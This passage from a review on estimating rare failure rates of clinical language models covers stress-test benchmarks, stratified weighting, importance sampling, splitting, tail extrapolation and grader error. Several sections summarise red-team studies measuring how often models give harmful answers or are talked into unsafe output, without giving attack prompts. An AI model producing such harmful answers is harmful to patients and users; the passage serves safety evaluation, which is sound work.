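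NOHARM is also far too small to find very rare failures. If a fault affects 1 in 10,000 consultations, the 100 base cases have only about a 1% chance of triggering it. The variants help little because each keeps the clinical substance of its base case. The researchers found a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between results from the same case. The 1,100 answers are therefore equivalent to only about 116 to 183 independent tests, by the formula for repeated prompts. A system with no severe errors on the benchmark could still make them in 1.6% to 2.6% of similar cases.

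### Where dangerous errors cluster

Most medical benchmarks treat all wrong answers alike, although some would hardly affect a patient and others could be fatal. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, and a radiologist labelled the wrong options by how dangerous they were. They count a wrong answer as a high-risk error if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement, so the category covers more than severe harm.

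When 34 models answered without any reference material, they got 73.5% of the questions right on average and made high-risk errors on 12.0%, so a little under half of their wrong answers were high-risk. With an elaborate search system, the models were more accurate on average than with a simple one (78.1% versus 76.0%), but they also made slightly more high-risk errors (10.3% versus 9.6%).

Better evidence helped much more. High-risk errors fell to 2.6% when the models received a short explanation by a clinician who knew the correct answer. That rate is closer to a best case than a forecast, because no hospital can supply explanations from someone who already knows the answer. Adding one distracting sentence raised the rate to 3.5%, an increase of about a third but only two extra questions per model.

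The high-risk errors were concentrated in a few of the 200 questions. On each of the worst 15, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models made a high-risk error. Those 15 must account for at least a third of all such errors. If Wind and colleagues had left them out, the average rate would have been between 5% and 8% instead of 12%. A stress test's failure rate can therefore depend heavily on whether its writers include a few particular questions.

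Clustering also makes a second opinion from another model less useful. Wind and colleagues let groups of three models vote, and on about 6% of questions asked without reference material, all three chose the same wrong option. Littlewood and Strigini predicted such shared failures for separately written programs. Asking one model repeatedly was little better, because its answers to the same question were nearly as consistent when it made a high-risk error as when it was right.

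### Do stress tests exaggerate the danger?

A developer could fairly object that the failure rates in these tests make its system look more dangerous than it is. Lim and colleagues tested each hazard equally often, so Gemini's 69% is an average over hazards, not patients. Nine-tenths of the invented users in VERA-MH are at some risk of suicide, a far higher share than among the users of a general chatbot. Hippocratic AI's error rate was about sixty times higher on its benchmark of urgent symptoms than on live calls.

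Even the ranking of systems can depend on the mix of scenarios tested. In MATRIX, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% overall and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64%. But when the simulated patient had an emergency unrelated to the consultation, Claude responded correctly 60% of the time and Gemini 40%. The two emergency figures come from only 30 conversations each, so the gap between them may be due to chance. If the gap is real, a service that often receives such emergencies would be safer with Claude.

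However, the objection doesn't justify ignoring the failures that a stress test finds. An input can be rare as a share of all conversations and still come from many people. Belli and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal intentions or plans to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT mishandled only 1 in 1,000 of them, 1,200 people a week would be affected. A random sample of all conversations would mostly cover other subjects, so it would have to be enormous to measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 within this group.

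Stress tests can also make a system look safer than it is. NOHARM added missing information to some cases, which may have made them easier. Scores were lower when the base cases were entered by hand into clinical AI products than when they were run through the developer interface, in every available comparison, though the tests were run on different dates. VERA-MH is available only in English, and its invented users mostly reflect life in the United States, so it may miss failures in other languages and countries.

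### Turning stress-test results into a failure rate

A tester can correct for the unrealistic mix of cases by weighting the results. The method is to divide the inputs into groups, called strata, and measure the failure rate in each. The overall rate is then

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ,

where *p*ᵢ is the failure rate in stratum *i* and *w*ᵢ is that stratum's share of real use. Suppose a tester grades 1,000 answers in each of three strata and gets these made-up results:

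| Type of question | Share of real use | Severe failures in 1,000 tests | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency symptoms | 1% | 20 | 0.02% |
| Stopping or changing a medicine | 2% | 10 | 0.02% |
| Everything else | 97% | 0 | 0% |

The system failed in 30 of 3,000 tests, or 1%. After weighting, the estimated failure rate in real use is 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. A random sample of 3,000 inputs would contain about one failure on average, and would have a 30% chance of containing none. The stratified test estimates the failure rates for emergencies and medicines much more precisely than a random sample would, and shows the developer where to look for faults.

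The tester can also reuse the results for a different population. In a clinic where 10% of questions describe emergency symptoms and 30% concern changes to medicines, the same system would fail about once in 200 answers. This assumes the clinic's questions in each stratum are about as hard as those in the test.

A weighted estimate still needs a large sample of routine questions. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3% in the "everything else" stratum. Because this stratum makes up 97% of use, it could add up to 0.29 percentage points to the overall rate, about seven times what the other two strata contribute together. Lowering that maximum contribution to 0.01 points would take about 29,000 routine tests without a failure.

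A company can estimate the weights from its users' conversations, but outside testers usually have no access to those conversations. Weighting also cannot turn every stress test into an estimate of risk. Nobody knows what share of real questions resemble the consultations that physicians picked for NOHARM, or the scenarios that the MedMistake program kept because a model had failed on them.

The method can badly underestimate the failure rate if the system has a fault that nobody has listed. Suppose 1 in 1,000 inputs asks about replacing something in the diet with a chemical, as the man with bromide poisoning did, and the system answers half of them dangerously. These questions fall under "everything else" and add 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate. That brings the true rate to 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100, which is more than double the tester's estimate.

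If the tester drew the 1,000 routine questions at random from real conversations, the tester would still have a 60% chance of seeing no failure of this kind, but the upper bound for the routine stratum would allow for such failures. If the tester wrote the questions from a list of common topics, the sample might contain no question about dietary chemicals. The bound would then apply only to the listed topics, and asking more questions about them would not reveal the fault.

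## Can the rate of a failure too rare to observe be estimated?

Testers can estimate a failure rate by weighting stress-test results only if they have seen some failures. If they have seen none, the rule of three still gives an upper bound, but the true rate could be just below that bound or a thousand times lower. Engineers and physicists can estimate very small probabilities with far fewer trials than plain sampling needs. Researchers have recently begun to adapt their methods to LLMs, but so far they have applied them to harmful requests, odd text and overlong answers, not to medical advice.

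Plain sampling estimates the failure rate by running the system *n* times and dividing the number of failures by *n*. If the true rate is *p*, the expected number of failures is *np*, and when *p* is small the count typically varies by about √(*np*). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(*np*). Reducing it to 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100/*p* runs. For a failure that occurs once in a million answers, that is 100 million answers. At five minutes per answer, one physician working full time would need more than 4,000 years to grade them.

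### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws answers from an altered system that fails more often, then gives each answer a weight that corrects for the alteration. The estimate is

*p̂* = (1/*n*) × Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ),

where *P*(*x*) is the probability that the real system gives answer *x*, *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the altered system gives it, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if the answer is a severe failure and 0 if it isn't.

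If the model wrongly continues "You can stop the tablets" with "today" once in 10,000 answers, a tester could alter it to pick "today" once in 10 and draw 1,000 answers. About 100 will contain the error. Each of these is weighted by its original probability divided by its altered one, which is 1/10,000 ÷ 1/10, or 1/1,000. The estimated error rate is then 100 × 1/1,000 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. This estimate has a relative error of about 10%, and plain sampling would need a million answers to match it.

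The weights can correct only for failures that appear in the sample. Suppose the real system also tells patients to double their dose in 9 of every 10,000 answers, and the alteration happens to reduce this error to 1 in 100,000. The true failure rate is now 1 in 1,000. But 1,000 answers from the altered system have a 99% chance of containing no double-dose error, in which case the tester will report a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a 10% margin of error. That estimate is ten times too low, and the tester cannot tell this from the data. In the other 1% of tests, a double-dose answer gets a weight of 90 and raises the estimate to about 9%. The method is still correct on average, but only because rare, huge overestimates balance the many underestimates.

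In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculated the difference between a model's average activations on unsafe and safe examples, then added it to the model's activations as it generated text. Adding more of this difference produces more harmful answers, but they may be unlike those the original model would give. The researchers therefore mixed the altered model with the original, and used only the original after the first few tokens.

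A test of importance sampling used five open models and 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a deceptive email to obtain bank details. At temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it wrote 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling produced broadly the same estimates of harmful-answer rates as this plain sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which plain sampling had found no harmful answer, so it didn't check the rarest cases.

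Some of the estimates are far too small to check. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated rate of harmful answers from the model Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. For the most harmful of 25 rewordings, it was 1.5 in 1,000. Plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates do draw harmful answers, but it could not confirm the rate of 5 in a trillion. A badly chosen alteration would also produce an estimate that small.

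*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which repeated runs agreed on an estimate that was too low. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to requests about illegal goods 0.25% of the time. Over five runs of 1,024 samples each, Twisted SMC, a method that learns to steer the model towards failures, gave an estimate of 0.00% with a spread of 0.00%. Plain sampling of 1,024 answers would have found at least one failure 92% of the time. Angell and colleagues' method overestimated the rate for the same requests, averaging 0.57%.

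Changing the definition of failure can also make an altered sampling distribution unsuitable. Liu and colleagues tuned several methods to find very toxic stories from a small model, then reused the same samples with a lower threshold for toxicity. The true rate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000, but the two methods that rely on an altered distribution estimated it at only about 11 or 12. A hospital that broadened its definition of severe harm after a test would risk a similar underestimate.

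Altering the inputs instead of the model has its own problems. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, searched for inputs that make small models produce a particular rare word. They found importance sampling more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal numbers, and both more accurate than plain sampling. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran the same methods on the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest words. They point out that Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined at zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a tester in practice doesn't know.

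### Importance sampling without the probabilities

Calculating the weights usually requires the probability of each answer, which many companies don't disclose. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoid this with a technique from statistical physics. They give each answer a score *s*(*x*) and sample from

*Q*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) × e^(*λs*(*x*)) / *Z*,

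where *λ* sets how strongly the sampling favours high scores and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight *P*/*Q* is then *Z* × e^(−*λs*(*x*)), from which the model's own probability has disappeared. To draw from *Q*, the software cuts an answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to how the score has changed. It does this repeatedly at ten values of *λ* in each direction and estimates *Z* by combining the runs.

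Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories. They measured how often it writes something very hard to read when continuing a single opening about a rhinoceros. By generating about as much text as 4.2 million ordinary stories contain, they could estimate frequencies orders of magnitude lower than they could have measured from those stories. No reference values exist for frequencies that low. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly their full value, so the researchers trust only their order of magnitude.

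Many of the hardest texts were strings of repeated syllables ("Trurururu") rather than sophisticated prose. They met the definition but probably weren't what people worried about readability had in mind.

### Splitting a rare event into commoner steps

Splitting, also called subset simulation, replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. The tester needs a severity score and a series of rising thresholds. If *F*₁ is the event that an answer reaches the first threshold, *F*₂ the second, and *F*ₖ the one for severe failure, then

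*p* = *P*(*F*₁) × *P*(*F*₂ | *F*₁) × … × *P*(*F*ₖ | *F*ₖ₋₁),

where *P*(*F*₂ | *F*₁) is the probability that an answer reaches the second threshold given that it has reached the first.

Suppose a tester scores 1,000 ordinary answers and sets the first threshold so that the worst 100 reach it. The tester then builds a new set of 1,000 by making small random changes to those 100, discarding any change that takes an answer back below the threshold. The worst 100 of the new set determine the second threshold, and the tester repeats the process. If the sixth threshold is the one for severe failure, the estimated rate of severe failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, from about 6,000 answers.

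Those 6,000 answers don't give the 10% precision that plain sampling gets from 100 million. Even if all the samples were independent, the errors of the six steps would combine to a relative error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million answers to match that. Splitting reaches 10% with about 32,000 answers, compared with 100 million for plain sampling.

In practice the samples aren't independent, because each new answer is a variation on an old one. If all 1,000 answers in the fourth round descend from two or three in the first, they provide far less information than 1,000 independent answers would. The tester may also miss a kind of failure that is very different from the answers kept from the first round.

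Liu and colleagues' Weighted Ensemble method applies splitting to answers while the model is writing them. The software starts many answers to the same prompt, pauses them at intervals, and groups them by how likely they seem to turn harmful. It copies answers in groups that have few, drops some from groups that have many, and adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. If 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look dangerous, the software might turn them into 500 copies, each with a weight of 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. If 50 of the copies end in a severe failure, they add 50/50,000, or 1 in 1,000, to the estimated failure rate. Bad grouping makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

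On one story prompt, a slightly larger TinyStories model wrote toxic text about 1.24 times in 100,000. Over 40 runs, the average estimates from three good versions of Weighted Ensemble were within 5% of this rate. But this reference value has a relative error of nearly 30%, because it comes from about a million samples, which at that rate contain only 13 toxic stories. Estimates from single runs of the most efficient version typically varied by more than the rate itself. That version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision, a much smaller saving than the theory of splitting suggests. On Llama-3.1-8B, where harmful answers were common enough to count directly, the average errors were between 14% and 26%.

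### How good are the reference values?

A low reported error means little if the reference value is uncertain or the failure isn't really rare. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong et al., 2026) reports an average error of 2.6% for estimates of how often users will talk Llama-3.1-8B into unsafe answers, but it measures that error against reference values that were uncertain by about 28%. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. The overall failure rate was low only because the researchers multiplied that success rate by an assumed share of attackers among all users, such as 1 in 1,000.

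The method spares testers from designing a severity score by hand. The software passes each answer to a judge model and calculates the score from the judge's activations, using examples already labelled as safe or unsafe. On distorted images of handwritten digits, this was far more accurate than an older form of splitting, which estimated a 0.40% error rate as 0.96%. But the score depends on the labelled examples. With a new style of attack, the method's error was about 42% until Wang and colleagues recalibrated it with examples of that attack. Clinical testers looking for a failure that nobody has seen have no such examples.

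Wang and colleagues also prove that, under the method's assumptions and with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true rate, even if the tester stops early. This limits how far the method can overstate the danger. For safety, a limit on how far it can understate the danger would matter more, and the proof doesn't provide one.

Parulekar and Liu ran a much stricter test, using words that small models produce for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They calculated reference values from 4.3 billion samples, but the rarest words appeared only about four times each. Their method, GA-AMLS, fits a probability distribution to the activations near the model's output and applies splitting to that distribution. The score is how far the tested word is from being the model's top choice.

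They also designed a scoring rule for judging such estimates. If *q* is the true rate and *p̂* the estimate, the penalty is

∫ (*t* − *q*)(*t* + *ε*)^(−*α*) d*t*, from *t* = *q* to *t* = *p̂*.

The small number *ε* keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and *α* sets how much worse it is to estimate too low than too high. At *α* = 1.5, the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is about the same as for one ten times too high. At *α* = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is nearly five times as large.

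The choice of penalty changes which method does best. With the roughly even penalty, GA-AMLS did best on two of three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, a simpler method did better because it tends to overestimate. Neither method was precise for individual words. The spread of errors ranged from a factor of about 4 to about 1,000, depending on the method and model. The largest model had four layers, far fewer than any commercial chatbot, and Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are not a safety certificate.

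### Testing a model through its public interface

A hospital usually can't see a commercial model's activations, so it needs a method that works with text alone. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) developed such a method, RARETRAP, and tried it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured how often a model writes far too much, which wastes computing power but isn't a medical harm.

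RARETRAP generates random prompts using the vocabulary of a small separate model, then applies splitting to the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, produced at least 20,000 pieces of text for about 1 prompt in 3,000. RARETRAP reached this estimate in four rounds, with thresholds of 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 pieces, using 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling would need about 300,000 prompts to estimate the same rate with a 10% error. GPT-5.4 produced outputs that long for 1.3% of prompts.

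Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four other cases, and the average of five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval each time. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. In tests on open models, using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates up to a hundredfold. The prompts are strings of 40 pieces of text picked by a formula, and nobody knows how often real users send anything like them. The researchers therefore describe their results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often the problem occurs in use.

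### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Another approach is to measure how risky the worst prompts in a small sample are and predict how risky the worst prompts in a larger one will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability *p*ᵢ of a dangerous answer, even if no such answer had appeared. They converted each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*ᵢ), took the ten highest, and fitted a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it. They then extended the line to predict the risk of the worst prompt in a larger sample.

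Suppose 1 prompt in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous answer, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. If *p* is the worst prompt's chance of a dangerous answer, the straight line means that −ln *p* is multiplied by the same factor each time the sample grows tenfold. Here that factor is 6.91/9.21, or 0.75. In 100,000 prompts, −ln *p* should be about 3.89, which makes *p* about 2%. In a million prompts, *p* should be about 5%.

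Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. Some misses were much larger, which raised the average error over all forecasts to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

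Most of these experiments measured the probability of one dangerous sentence, which is quick to calculate but ignores other ways of saying the same thing. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the prompts the model receives in use, and that the ten worst already show the shape of the tail. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, allows three shapes under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the line straight. This assumption held up fairly well in their tests, which extended the line over at most three powers of ten.

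Extrapolating from the ten worst prompts would not work for a separate cluster of failures, such as the made-up system's dangerous answers about stopping anti-seizure drugs. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no question on that subject. The ten worst prompts would then all concern other subjects, so extending a line through them would give no information about how often those answers occur.

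Angell and colleagues combined importance sampling with this kind of forecasting. They estimated the risk of 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests and used 30% of them to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests, so the task was easier than predicting what a new user will ask.

### Which methods an outside tester can use

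| Method | Approach | What the tester varies | Access to the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Importance sampling | Answers to one prompt | Activations and token probabilities |
| Rare Event Analysis (Dorman and colleagues) | Importance sampling | Answers to one prompt | Text only, if the tester can restart a partial answer |
| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Splitting | Answers to one prompt | Activations, in the best version |
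| GA-AMLS (Parulekar and Liu) | Splitting | Activations | Activations |
| SCARCE (Wang and colleagues) | Splitting | Attack conversations | Text only, plus the activations of a judge model |
| RARETRAP (Eshra and colleagues) | Splitting | Prompts | Text only |
| Jones and colleagues | Tail extrapolation | Prompts | Token probabilities, or text only with many runs per prompt |

Token probabilities are the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text. Other estimators include those in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) and *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*. Vendors can use any of these methods on their own models, but a hospital that buys a hosted product is largely limited to the text-only ones unless the vendor gives it more access.

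### What a clinical test would need

None of these studies tested a clinical AI system, and a search of preprints posted since June 2025 found none that had. Angell and colleagues mention medicine only as a future use. Someone may have published a clinical application elsewhere, but the methods are still new to medicine.

Splitting needs a severity score that rises gradually as answers become more dangerous. Dorman and colleagues' method has the same requirement, and they expect building such scores to be a major part of applying it. The nine-point harm ratings in NOHARM could be a starting point for errors of commission. For example, an answer that suggests halving a dose too quickly is more dangerous than one that is vague about timing, but less dangerous than one that says to stop the drug today. Errors of omission are harder to score this way because an otherwise excellent answer about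 chest pain may fail to mention calling an ambulance, and there may be no intermediate version for the tester to find first. One option is to score how strongly each answer recommends urgent care, but someone would have to show that weak recommendations are a step towards omitting the recommendation altogether.

The tester also needs a realistic distribution of patient inputs. Methods that vary only the answers estimate the failure rate of one prompt, so the tester still has to sample many prompts, as with repeated runs.

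Methods that vary the prompts could in principle gradually find the questions that draw dangerous answers, but they must start from a distribution that resembles real use. Eshra and colleagues' hundredfold differences show how much the starting distribution matters. A company could build one from its users' conversations. It would then need a way to make small changes to a patient's message while keeping unusual messages as rare as they are in real life, and existing simulated patients are not faithful enough for this.

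The grader has to be reliable as well, because a method that selects answers with high danger scores will also select answers that the grader has wrongly scored high. Physicians could grade 6,000 answers in about 500 hours, but splitting can't begin a new round until somebody has graded the previous round's answers. An LLM judge would probably do most of the grading, with physicians checking the answers that determine the result.

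A sensible first trial would use a failure common enough for plain sampling to confirm the estimate, such as one that occurs 1 in 1,000 times. The tester could also plant a fault with a known, much lower rate and see whether the method recovers that rate. Success would be good evidence that the method works for faults of that kind, but a different fault might still give no warning in the severity score.

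Until such trials exist, a clinical estimate of one in a million from 6,000 answers would depend heavily on the score and on how the tester generated the later rounds. Only the first 1,000 answers would be an ordinary random sample. If none of those was a severe failure, the tester could use the rule of three to exclude only rates above about 1 in 330.

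## How do grading errors distort the measured rate?

Every method described so far depends on a grader recognising dangerous answers. Sensitivity is the share of severe failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that the grader passes. Low sensitivity raises the upper bound on the failure rate after a failure-free test, but when failures are rare, imperfect specificity usually distorts the measured rate far more.

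Suppose a system produces a million outputs, and 1 in 10,000 is a severe failure. The grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which would be good enough for many purposes.

| | Outputs | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe failures | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Acceptable outputs | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 | 989,911 |

The grader flags about 1% of outputs, which is 100 times the true failure rate. Only 1 flag in 112 marks a real failure. A system that never failed would still get about 10,000 flags per million outputs, and fixing nine-tenths of the failures would reduce the number of flags by less than 1%.

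### Correcting the apparent rate

A tester who knows the grader's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) can work backwards to the true rate. If *p* is the true failure rate, the apparent rate *a* is

*a* = Se × *p* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *p*),

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*a* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to LLM judges (language models that grade other models' outputs). In the example, the correction gives (0.010089 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0.0001, which is the true rate.

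The corrected estimate is right only because the specificity is exactly 99%. If the tester assumes 99% and the real figure is 98.9%, the grader will flag 11,089 outputs and the formula will give a failure rate of about 1 in 820, twelve times too high. If the real figure is 99.1%, the formula will give an impossible rate of minus 0.1%. The same mistakes would hardly matter for a common failure. If the true rate were 10%, a real specificity of 98.9% would raise the estimate only to 10.1%.

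Some researchers replace negative rate estimates, which are impossible, with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study of scientific peer review. The judge's specificity was 96.8%, so any apparent rate below 3.2% became zero. A clinical tester who did the same could report a failure rate of zero for a dangerous system. Even if the tester knew the specificity was exactly 99%, chance variation in false alarms would produce an estimate of zero or less about 19% of the time.

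More calibration isn't a practical solution. To estimate the true rate to within about 10%, physicians would have to check the grader on roughly 125 million acceptable outputs, when they could get the same precision by grading a million outputs themselves.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative called PPI++, which starts with the failure rate that people found in a random sample, then adjusts it according to how the judge's flag rate differs between that sample and the full test. This avoids the unstable division, but when failures are this rare, using it with the grader in the example would reduce the number of outputs physicians need to grade by less than 1%.

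Low sensitivity can also leave no apparent rate to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of known defect types in automated transaction agents, and in one part of the test the judge flagged nothing.

### Two-stage review

An imperfect grader is better used to select outputs for physicians to read. In the example, physicians would read the 10,089 flagged outputs, which would take about 840 hours at five minutes each. If they made no mistakes, they would find the 90 real failures and discard the false alarms. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar approach, in which an LLM screens outputs and clinicians inspect a sample of its work.

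The physicians also need to read a random sample of the outputs that the screen passed. Suppose the screen's sensitivity is really 20%. The physicians would find 20 of the 100 failures among the flagged outputs and report a rate of 1 in 50,000. The other 80 would stay uncounted, however carefully the physicians read the flagged outputs. A random sample of 30,000 unflagged outputs would have a 91% chance of containing at least one of those 80.

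The original screen misses only 10 failures, so the same sample would probably contain none of them. By the rule of three, the unflagged outputs could then contain up to 99 failures, so the true rate would lie between about 0.9 and 1.9 in 10,000. The physicians would have read about 40,000 outputs in total. If they had read that many at random instead and found the expected four failures, the 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 2.6 in 10,000. A sample of only 1,000 unflagged outputs would be much less useful, because even if it contained no failures, there could still be almost 3,000 among the unflagged outputs.

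Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, used this design outside medicine, to count Texas police crash reports that mention a pregnant person. A keyword search flagged 6,840 of 5,018,079 reports, and a model confirmed 5,333 of them. The same model then read about a tenth of the reports that the search had not flagged. After correcting for what the search missed and for the model's errors, which people measured on a sample, they estimated a total of 5,467, with a 95% interval from 5,306 to 5,577. Their task was easier than a clinical one because an officer who records a pregnancy has to mention it somehow, whereas a keyword search can't find an answer that leaves out the advice to call an ambulance.

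The second stage also requires very accurate physicians. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the 9,999 false alarms in the example, they would add about 100 failures that never happened, more than the 90 real ones.

### How far clinicians agree

Asgari and colleagues ran one of the largest manual reviews of clinical notes written by an LLM. GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of mock consultations, using 18 set-ups. Fifty doctors checked the notes on CREOLA, a platform built for the purpose, with two doctors reviewing each note. They looked for hallucinations (statements the transcript didn't support) and omissions. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, and 84 of those were major, or about 1 in every 155 sentences overall.

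A senior clinician settled disagreements, but the main text doesn't report how often the two doctors disagreed. That number would help readers estimate how many errors both doctors missed. If each doctor had found 60 major errors, with 45 in common, each would have caught 75% of the other's, which suggests a total of 80, including five that neither noticed. Even that estimate would be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to spot. The doctors received £5 a note, and an average note had 29 sentences to compare with 110 in the transcript, so some may have read quickly. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose software produced the notes.

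Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, did measure agreement about severity. Two clinicians independently rated 114 poor recommendations on the WHO's five-degree harm scale and gave the same rating 78.1% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

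so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their kappa was 0.716, or 0.805 when near misses got partial credit. This is good agreement, but it may not carry over to ordinary answers. The researchers had written the recommendations to be bad, and clinicians judged only 13 of the full set of 259 to be harmless.

Other clinical tests found much less agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental health experts rated the severity of potential harm in AI responses, and their agreement was no better than chance by one standard measure. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes cases, and more because they held different clinical principles than because they were careless. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots support people in crisis, clinicians agreed fairly well when they applied detailed criteria to a conversation's final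 reply (kappa about 0.64). When they judged whether each turn was safe, their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa about 0.03), and the researchers withdrew those labels.

Sometimes the clinicians define harm differently. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) reports that two raters agreed on whether an answer was harmful for 82.8% of 128 answers, but their kappa was only 0.22. Nearly all the disagreements concerned unintelligible or evasive answers in Hausa to questions about emergencies. One rater considered these answers harmful because the patient wouldn't learn what to do, while the other looked only for harmful content. The researchers adopted the first definition, which seems right for a patient who needs an ambulance, but kept the low kappa as their measure of reliability.

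The rule for settling disagreements between raters can greatly change the measured rate. Lopez and colleagues used the more severe of two ratings, while *First, do NOHARM* required unanimity for a severe rating and lowered disputed ones by a grade. Suppose each rater independently recognises 80% of severe errors and wrongly calls 5% of other errors severe. Taking the more severe of two ratings catches 96% of severe errors but mislabels almost 10% of the others. Requiring all three of three raters to call an error severe mislabels only about 1 in 8,000 of the others but catches just 51% of severe errors.

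### How LLM judges compare with clinicians

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared four LLM judges with clinicians on VERA-MH, the test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, with three rating each conversation. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The clinicians' alpha with one another was 0.77. The judges' alpha with the clinicians' majority view ranged from 0.77 to 0.82, so by this measure the judges did as well as another clinician would.

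The judges were less reliable at identifying the most dangerous behaviour. When most clinicians had chosen "High Potential for Harm", the judges gave the same rating between 77.4% and 84.9% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest sensitivity by this measure despite having the highest overall agreement, while GPT-5.2 had the highest sensitivity and a lower overall agreement of 0.78. The differences in overall agreement are within the margin of error, but they show why a tester shouldn't choose a judge by overall agreement alone.

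Dangerous behaviour was also common in this test, at 23.9% of the clinicians' ratings. GPT-4o, as judge, wrongly gave the most dangerous rating in about 6% of comparisons where a clinician had seen little or no danger. At that rate it would raise about 60,000 false alarms in a million acceptable outputs. The true number would probably be lower, because most everyday conversations are easier to judge than those in VERA-MH. So a tester can't simply use a judge's specificity from a stress test to correct results from routine use.

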